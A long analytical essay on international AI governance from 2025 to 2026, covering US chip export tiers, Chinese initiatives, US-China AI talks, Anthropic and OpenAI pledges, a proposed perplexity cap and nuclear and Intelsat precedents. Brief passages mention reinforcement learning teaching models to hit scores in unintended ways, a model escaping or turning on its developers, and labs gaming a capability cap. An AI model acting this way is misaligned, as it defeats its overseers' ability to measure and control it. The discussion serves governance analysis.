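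- A local company could apply for trusted status and build up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. It would have to meet American standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and report on its chips.
- An American cloud company could build data centres there outside the quota, if it kept at least three-quarters of its AI compute in the first tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

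This was the closest the United States has come to a stewardship offer in AI. It proposed to spread the benefits of a dangerous technology while controlling who held it, much as President Bush's 2004 plan offered reactor fuel to countries that gave up enrichment. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model.

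All the duties fell on the recipients. The United States did not promise to fill any order or accept inspection of its own data centres, and other governments had no say in which tier they were placed in. Since the rule was an ordinary regulation, the next administration could change it without asking Congress or anyone abroad.

The European Commission objected the same day. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a statement that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They also had a practical objection, because goods move freely inside the EU and the rule put Germany and Poland in different tiers.

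On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Because the quotas never took effect, no government had to accept or refuse them, and there is no way to know how many would have accepted the security conditions. Most of the middle tier welcomed the withdrawal, but companies that had started preparing for trusted status learned that American terms could be withdrawn within four months.

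### Selling the American stack

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed to export American hardware, models, software and standards to all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". An executive order issued the same day told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages, from chips and servers to models and applications. The government would support the packages it chose with loans, guarantees and insurance against political risk.

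A buyer would get a working system and perhaps cheap finance. In return, it would have to accept American security conditions and, in practice, depend on American suppliers for years. Sellers still needed export licences, and the order, like most executive orders, stated that it created no legally enforceable rights. Washington was promoting exports for strategic reasons and did not offer to manage anything on the buyer's behalf.

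This dependence differs from that of India's Tarapur power station, which needed new American uranium every year, because a chip keeps working after a dispute. But software updates, spare parts and the next generation of chips can all stop, and a customer that reaches an American model through an American cloud could lose access within hours. Something similar happened in India in July 2025, when Microsoft cut off services to the refiner Nayara Energy after the EU sanctioned it because of its Russian part-owner. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

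### How the Gulf, Europe and India responded

The Gulf states bought the most and made the largest concessions in return. G42, the leading AI company in the UAE, had close ties to Chinese suppliers until the US government objected. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023 that "we cannot work with both sides". G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under an assurance agreement that the US and UAE governments supported.

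In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced a data-centre campus there that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. The UAE agreed to align its security rules with American ones, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. The Commerce Department did not authorise chip sales to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain until November 2025. Each company could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

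G42 had a poor alternative to the American offer, because no Chinese supplier could match Nvidia's chips in quality or quantity. Under the acceptance rule, its choice is therefore weak evidence that it trusted the United States. G42 also showed its commitment by giving up its Chinese partners before it had the chips, while the United States gave up nothing that it could not take back by refusing a licence.

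The UAE chose American hardware but kept some independence in software. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had been publishing its own Falcon models since 2023. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model they built on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Europe responded by spending. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. That September she told the European Parliament that this must be "Europe's Independence Moment". France has also backed Mistral, a Paris company that develops its own models.

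In 2024 India approved a programme worth about $1.2 billion to buy computing power and develop Indian AI models. By late 2025 the programme's shared pool had about 38,000 processors, which start-ups and researchers could rent at subsidised prices. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governing AI was also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". A year later India and the United States said they intended to trade more goods, including graphics processors.

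Much of this independence is partial. The European and Indian centres run mostly on chips that American companies design, so neither would be secure against new American export controls. But in a dispute with the United States, a country that owns its chips and trains its own models would lose the next upgrade, while one that rents everything could lose the whole service. Having its own capacity therefore makes it safer for a country to buy American technology in the meantime.

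### What China has offered

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after the first US chip export controls. It declared that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. Any government outside the American alliance system could agree with that without giving anything up. The initiative did not require inspections or commit China to any specific help.

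Governments did support the general idea. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI that March. In December 2024 China and Zambia launched a group at the United Nations to continue the work, and more than 80 countries attended. This support was easy to give because neither resolution obliged anyone to share chips or models.

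In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang went further and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, provisionally based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A permanent body that spread the technology and coordinated its rules could be a form of stewardship. But Li did not say what China would contribute, how members would vote or whether anyone could inspect Chinese laboratories. Eisenhower's first proposal for an atomic agency was also vague, but he did suggest that the nuclear powers contribute some uranium.

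The United States has held back from every body of this kind. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. That September, Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. The day before, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, which they had organised without waiting for the United States or China.

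### Models that nobody can take back

China's most useful contribution came from its companies. In January 2025 the start-up DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones of the time, under a licence that let anyone use and modify it. Alibaba and others have released many more open-weight models. A government or company that downloads such a model can run it on its own machines, without the developer's permission or knowledge.

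Releasing a model's weights solves part of the commitment problem, because users can keep running a model they have downloaded without relying on the supplier to keep a promise of future access. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app within days, and Australia and Taiwan barred it from government devices, largely because the service sent data to China. India and Singapore took advantage of the available weights. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers, and in November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its regional language model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

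Countries that download an open model still face risks. The model may carry political censorship or a hidden flaw. It also goes out of date within months, and no company has promised to release its next model openly. The developer gives up any power to police misuse, so open release is more a gift than a form of stewardship.

Beijing has since given users a reason to worry about that next model by proposing, on 16 October 2026, export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain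 freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The draft is much milder than the American controls, and preventing misuse is a legitimate aim for a country that publishes powerful models. But it would give Beijing a say over releases that companies had decided for themselves. A government that chose Chinese models because nobody could cut off its access would keep the ones it had already downloaded, but would depend on Chinese licensing for later ones. The draft is also awkward to defend because Beijing objected in 2023 to barriers in the AI supply chain.

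### The September summit in Washington

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. They took up the subject again at trade consultations in September 2026, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' published accounts of what they had agreed, which are nearly identical. The governments agreed to hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The next exchange was to happen "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the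 technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text still called it AI. This discrepancy is small, but it is a reason to be careful with any agreement that only one side reports.

The channel could be valuable if a model escaped its developers' control or attacked another country's computers, because the victim might otherwise blame the developers' government. But *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the American fact sheet did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what kind of notice each side would give. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create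 a risk of war.

Chinese commentators noticed the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, suggested that the November talks should first settle what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The two sides would then have to decide which events to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a side that failed to report an event. The commentary also suggested bringing more countries into the discussion.

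Washington was least likely to accept that last item. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The other items involve the transparency-security trade-off. A useful incident report would reveal to a rival what a model can do and where its developer's defences failed, but omitting those details might make the report useless.

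### "When you're leading, you don't open it up"

Within a week, Trump had rejected calls to work more closely with China on AI safety, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) also reported a voluntary accord with six American technology companies.

This is an unusually frank account of a leader's incentives. If the United States expects to stay ahead, it has more to lose than to gain by showing a rival how it tests its models. The argument is weaker for safety than for capability, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could also harm Americans, and some safety methods would help China prevent one without helping it build a stronger model. Trump declined to share an advantage he already had, whereas Reagan had offered at Reykjavik to share one he did not yet have.

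Trump's Treasury Secretary, Bessent, described something slightly broader. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Trump's next meeting with Xi, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue.

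The leaders met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Trump said afterwards that they both thought some guardrails, at least minimal ones, were a good thing. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump* (2026), a report in the Danish newspaper B.T. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls again, extending them to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

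Bessent announced the most specific result the next day, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In one interview, as quoted by AsiaOne, he applied the rule first to "any military decisions" and then only to a "major military operation". Those are very different promises, since armed forces already use AI to suggest targets and steer drones. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military AI. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

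A narrower promise from 2024 is better documented. When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, both governments reported agreeing that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 statement may turn out to extend that promise, but for now it is one official's description of a conversation. Nobody could verify compliance with it, because a weapon looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved the strike.

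There is no clear public evidence that the promised November exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and either government could count that discussion as keeping the promise, since the September texts used only the word "exchange". But neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's later remarks mention a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, five days after the meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

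## What AI companies have promised and what outsiders can check, 2025 to 2026

Private companies train the leading American models and decide who may use them, so other governments have to judge offers from companies as well as from states. The most important offers have come from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. No government signed or ratified these offers, so there is little record of acceptance. The better evidence is how much of each promise an outsider could check, whether competitors had to match it, and what the company would lose by breaking it.

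### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was unusually good at hacking. The company gave selected organisations access to it under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

Anthropic chose the recipients itself. The partners it named at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, were all based in the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's hacking ability, but that is much narrower than using a model to protect a country's banks or hospitals.

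Foreign users still benefited, because when Microsoft repairs a flaw, it does so for customers everywhere. The arrangement resembled the nuclear bargain in which a country receives reactor fuel but not the plant that makes it. Governments that run software written in their own countries benefited least, since no Glasswing partner was responsible for checking it.

Those left out could wait or turn to a competitor, but turning to a competitor soon looked less promising because OpenAI adopted a similar policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest hacking abilities at first.

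Waiting worked better for those not selected, because on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had a head start of about two months. Anthropic still decides which cybersecurity and biomedical organisations may use the less restricted versions.

Outsiders could check some of the claims. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic also kept a public ledger of flaws that its models had found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers,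 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). That is a fix rate of about 4%. Slow maintainers may be largely to blame, but outsiders could not have measured the problem without the ledger.

### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

Anthropic was more open with its first discoveries in cryptography. In July 2026 it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use.

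Other experts could test these results, some more easily than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run the code for a full attack, such as the one on HAWK, and see whether it recovers the keys. A modest speed-up like the AES result is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem describes the right problem.

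In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, said they would not publish their methods, and gave outsiders nothing to run to check the claim. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, but they mentioned no other government.

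A foreign ministry could not tell from two official American notices of 2 December which of its own systems were at risk. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares them. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true, since a weakness might expose valuable secrets without letting criminals attack everyone at once.

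Britain learned more because the United States briefed it. Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Governments without a briefing had to rely on the American warnings and Britain's confirmation.

The case for this secrecy is strong, because publishing an attack before people can replace the vulnerable systems would help criminals use it. But the NSA, which also intercepts foreign communications, heard about the weaknesses before most people who relied on the affected algorithms did. Foreign governments also remember that the American standards agency, NIST, withdrew a random-number generator in 2014 after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a back door in it.

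Governments need less trust to follow the companies' advice to move to NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards. Cryptographers from many countries designed and attacked the candidates in an open competition, so a government's own experts can study them. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is expensive, and they would have little reason to hurry if they doubted their own findings.

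### The training delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several steps to slow the company down. The same day, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry and suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as the measure.

| Pledge | Who can verify it | Must rivals match it? | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
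| Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Staff, and outside evaluators with enough access | No | Lost trust; legal risk if the announcement was false |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | The same people | No | Small, because it is an experiment |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Anyone | No | Lost trust, as soon as a model goes on sale |
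| OpenAI proposes common limits based on perplexity | Each company would measure itself | Yes | None specified |

The delay applies to pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic moved the start from November to January to better secure its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

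Outsiders immediately wondered whether the delay was real. In the comments on the post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving its computers to the next stage anyway. Another answered that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. That is probably true of an outright lie, but an employee would have less to expose if the company had merely described a convenient gap between training runs as a sacrifice.

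Better evidence could come from embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with them. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. The announcement is on Apollo's website, alongside its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Evaluators with access to computing records could see whether a large training run had started. This would help a foreign government only if the evaluators were free to publish what they found.

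CNN's Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause covers the general release of new advanced models. Outsiders can check this without inspectors, because customers would notice a new model on sale. But the pause does not prevent Anthropic from using such models itself, and much of the danger that worries Amodei comes from that use.

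That danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with less and less human involvement. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. A short trial can still reveal practical problems, but a company can easily end it without breaking a promise.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how long these steps will delay dangerous capabilities. The group's model predicts that the six-week delay will postpone them by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay, so researchers can start the next run with better methods.

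| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, for every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide distributions, from a group that wants AI research paused as soon as possible. They also measure something different from Anthropic's stated purpose. If a six-week delay is enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the next model, it could be worthwhile even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

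Amodei emphasised the commercial sacrifice, writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Kydd's standard, moving staff to safety work and giving up part of a small lead is somewhat reassuring, although the company gives up less than it would in a six-week halt because its research continues.

The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about important facts, so Anthropic has a reason not to lie about having delayed a training run. But the law would rarely punish the company for changing its plans later.

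None of these pledges binds a competitor. Amodei hopes that others will follow voluntarily in what he calls a "Race to the Top", because recruits and customers prefer companies with responsible practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore encourages a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. If even the best practices are still inadequate, as he believes, improving them does not make up for speeding up the race to superintelligence.

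### Limits measured by perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that limits on how capable AI can be relative to people should loosen only as safeguards improve. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same.

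Their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure a week earlier. A pretrained model gives a probability *p* to the fragment of text that comes next. Its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of its average loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely options.

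OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss on this code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the 2022 model, and about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the same figures to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If, for example, companies agreed to stop at 0.70, going from 0.76 to that limit would take less than five months at the new pace, compared with almost three years at the old one.

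OpenAI made a concession by publishing these figures. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). METR could use the figures to find an acceleration that outsiders had been unable to measure, but it had to accept them as given.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's own curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining performance. Companies then teach the model to solve problems and write code through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability, according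 to The Rupture Brief. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a score of 149 for the later o3, again with roughly the same loss.

A cap on pretraining would therefore push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and can teach a model to get a high score in ways its developers did not intend. Kaplan also pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so nobody can compare their losses.

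Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fix the comparison fairly easily with a shared test. They worry more about cheating, because a cap would reverse companies' usual incentive and give them a reason to make their models look worse on the test. For example, a very capable model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. Auditors would catch that trick, but to catch a subtler one they might have to read the company's training methods and data. Those are the secrets a competitor would most like to have, so this is a commercial version of the transparency-security trade-off.

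The cap also creates a commitment problem. If companies keep discovering better training methods that the cap stops them from using, the unused methods accumulate, and the first company to break the agreement can jump further ahead the longer it has lasted. Larsen and colleagues would reduce this incentive by restricting research on training methods too. They still think a perplexity cap would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki did not name one.

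The education researcher Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), more bluntly called OpenAI's two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too dismissive, because OpenAI had just published sensitive data and had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what Altman and Brockman called a real competitive cost. But OpenAI has not announced a numerical limit that it will refuse to cross, so for now its proposal is an invitation to negotiate.

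### Who can change Anthropic's promises

Anthropic adopted its legal structure partly to bind itself. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider its public mission as well as profit. It is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so a foreign government or a member of the public who relied on the mission could not.

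Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this would not reduce that vote. Their control ends once the number of them in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

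This protects the company from ordinary investors, who might have objected to a training delay two weeks after buying their shares. It protects the company much less from the founders. The trustees could replace directors who abandoned the company's safety promises, but they are not required to enforce any particular pledge, such as the 14-day wait.

The trust's power has no end date, but its terms can be amended. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If the founders' share counts in such a vote, no amendment can pass without them. To pass one under a two-thirds threshold, for instance, they would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the votes that other shareholders hold. Because outsiders have no vote, this structure makes the founders' intentions more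 important to them.

### The Pentagon dispute

Even when founders want to keep a promise, their own government may pressure them to break it. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

A federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

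Anthropic risked government business and a long legal fight by holding to its conditions, which is better evidence of its sincerity than an essay could be. But the appeals court's reasoning should worry its foreign customers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic would need some of that ability to enforce limits on behalf of customers abroad.

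The surveillance condition also covered only Americans, so a foreign government could not have relied on it to protect its own citizens even if the Pentagon had agreed to it. And Anthropic may not know whether a customer is respecting its terms. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the American military's Maven targeting system reportedly ran Claude. After a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

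## Proposals that apply these precedents to AI

Writers who design international agreements on AI borrow heavily from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and found that they draw on it for institutions to copy, concepts such as deterrence, and examples of what failed. Nuclear history also makes radical ideas, such as an international monopoly, easier to take seriously.

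### Where the comparison breaks down

Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies develop most AI. Chesterman (2025) reports in *Silicon Sovereigns* that all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked in 2022 came from industry. Truman could offer to hand over Oak Ridge because the government owned it, but a president today would have to regulate, buy or seize a company's models first. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) see an advantage in private development, because companies have to obey the law and states often break treaties.

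AI also has far more civilian uses than atomic energy. In 1946 nobody knew what atomic energy would be worth to an economy, and a country could give up enrichment without disturbing its other industries. The chips that train a dangerous model can also serve hospitals and banks, so a country that accepts limits on them gives up more.

A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft as it would with uranium. Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy, and controls on chips would then do little to stop the thief from running the model.

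Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI's accident risks were subtle or seemed fantastic, whereas everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Governments take AI risks more seriously now that companies have withheld models because of their hacking abilities. But no AI disaster has occurred on the scale of Hiroshima, and Chesterman points out that many developing countries worry more about missing AI's benefits than about its misuse.

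For a rival, the most serious difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that the benefit of nuclear weapons plateaus. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a limit without falling dangerously behind. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau for AI, so a government that agrees to stay behind cannot tell how weak it will eventually become.

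Another difference could make a leader's promises more credible. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued that nuclear weapons are very unlikely to harm the country that owns them, while an advanced AI might well turn on its developers. That risk gives a leader its own reason to slow down, but only if the leader believes it is real.

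Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject the nuclear model altogether, arguing that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. They are right about most uses of AI. But Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, costs a lot to build and depends on equipment that inspectors can monitor. That describes the training of frontier models fairly well, though not the use of a model that anyone can download.

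### Clubs led by democracies

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their control of the chip supply as leverage, as nuclear exporters did with enriched uranium. Members of this coalition would regulate their own frontier developers to a common safety standard, keep advanced chips from non-members, and share the benefits of AI, especially with poorer members. The benefits could include subsidised models, reserved computing capacity or cash, and O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what they need.

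He warns that a state must not be able to collect chips and model weights as benefits and then leave. Giving members access over the internet would prevent this, but the leader could cut them off. Expulsion is also a weak threat against the United States, because the other members would depend on American chips and models.

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a more openly competitive coalition. Democracies would use their lead in AI to gain military superiority, and would offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in return for support. Eventually, their adversaries would be better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete. The essay compared this strategy to Atoms for Peace but did not propose voting rules, inspections or terms for leaving.

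Boudreaux and colleagues, whose RAND study Hatz summarises, argue that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. They base this on the Baruch Plan, which they think Moscow rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Stalin's decision to build a bomb was probably a more important reason, so the case only partly supports their argument. The argument is also about rivals rather than every country that receives an offer. Most countries joined the NPT, even though it locked in the advantage of five, because they had no bomb programme to give up. The argument is still serious for AI, because a locked-in lead could keep growing if AI does not plateau.

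### A leader that gave up votes

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more hopeful precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) points out that the United States could have built the network alone. Instead, it founded Intelsat in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5%.

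To get quick agreement on these terms, Washington promised to renegotiate them later, and it did. From 1973, the new terms capped the US share of the votes at 40% and began to take management away from the American company that had run the system. The United States accepted this loss of power partly because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them.

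Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States and eight allies would found a joint project and stop training frontier models outside it. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

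Under the proposal, the United States would accept unusually strong limits on its own control. Half of the computers would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. These safeguards would have to work even if American officials had taken over the buildings, and nobody has demonstrated that they would.

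The voting rules offer weaker protection. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all of the 23% on sale and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. Only the rule about founders would then restrain it.

### An international developer and shared access

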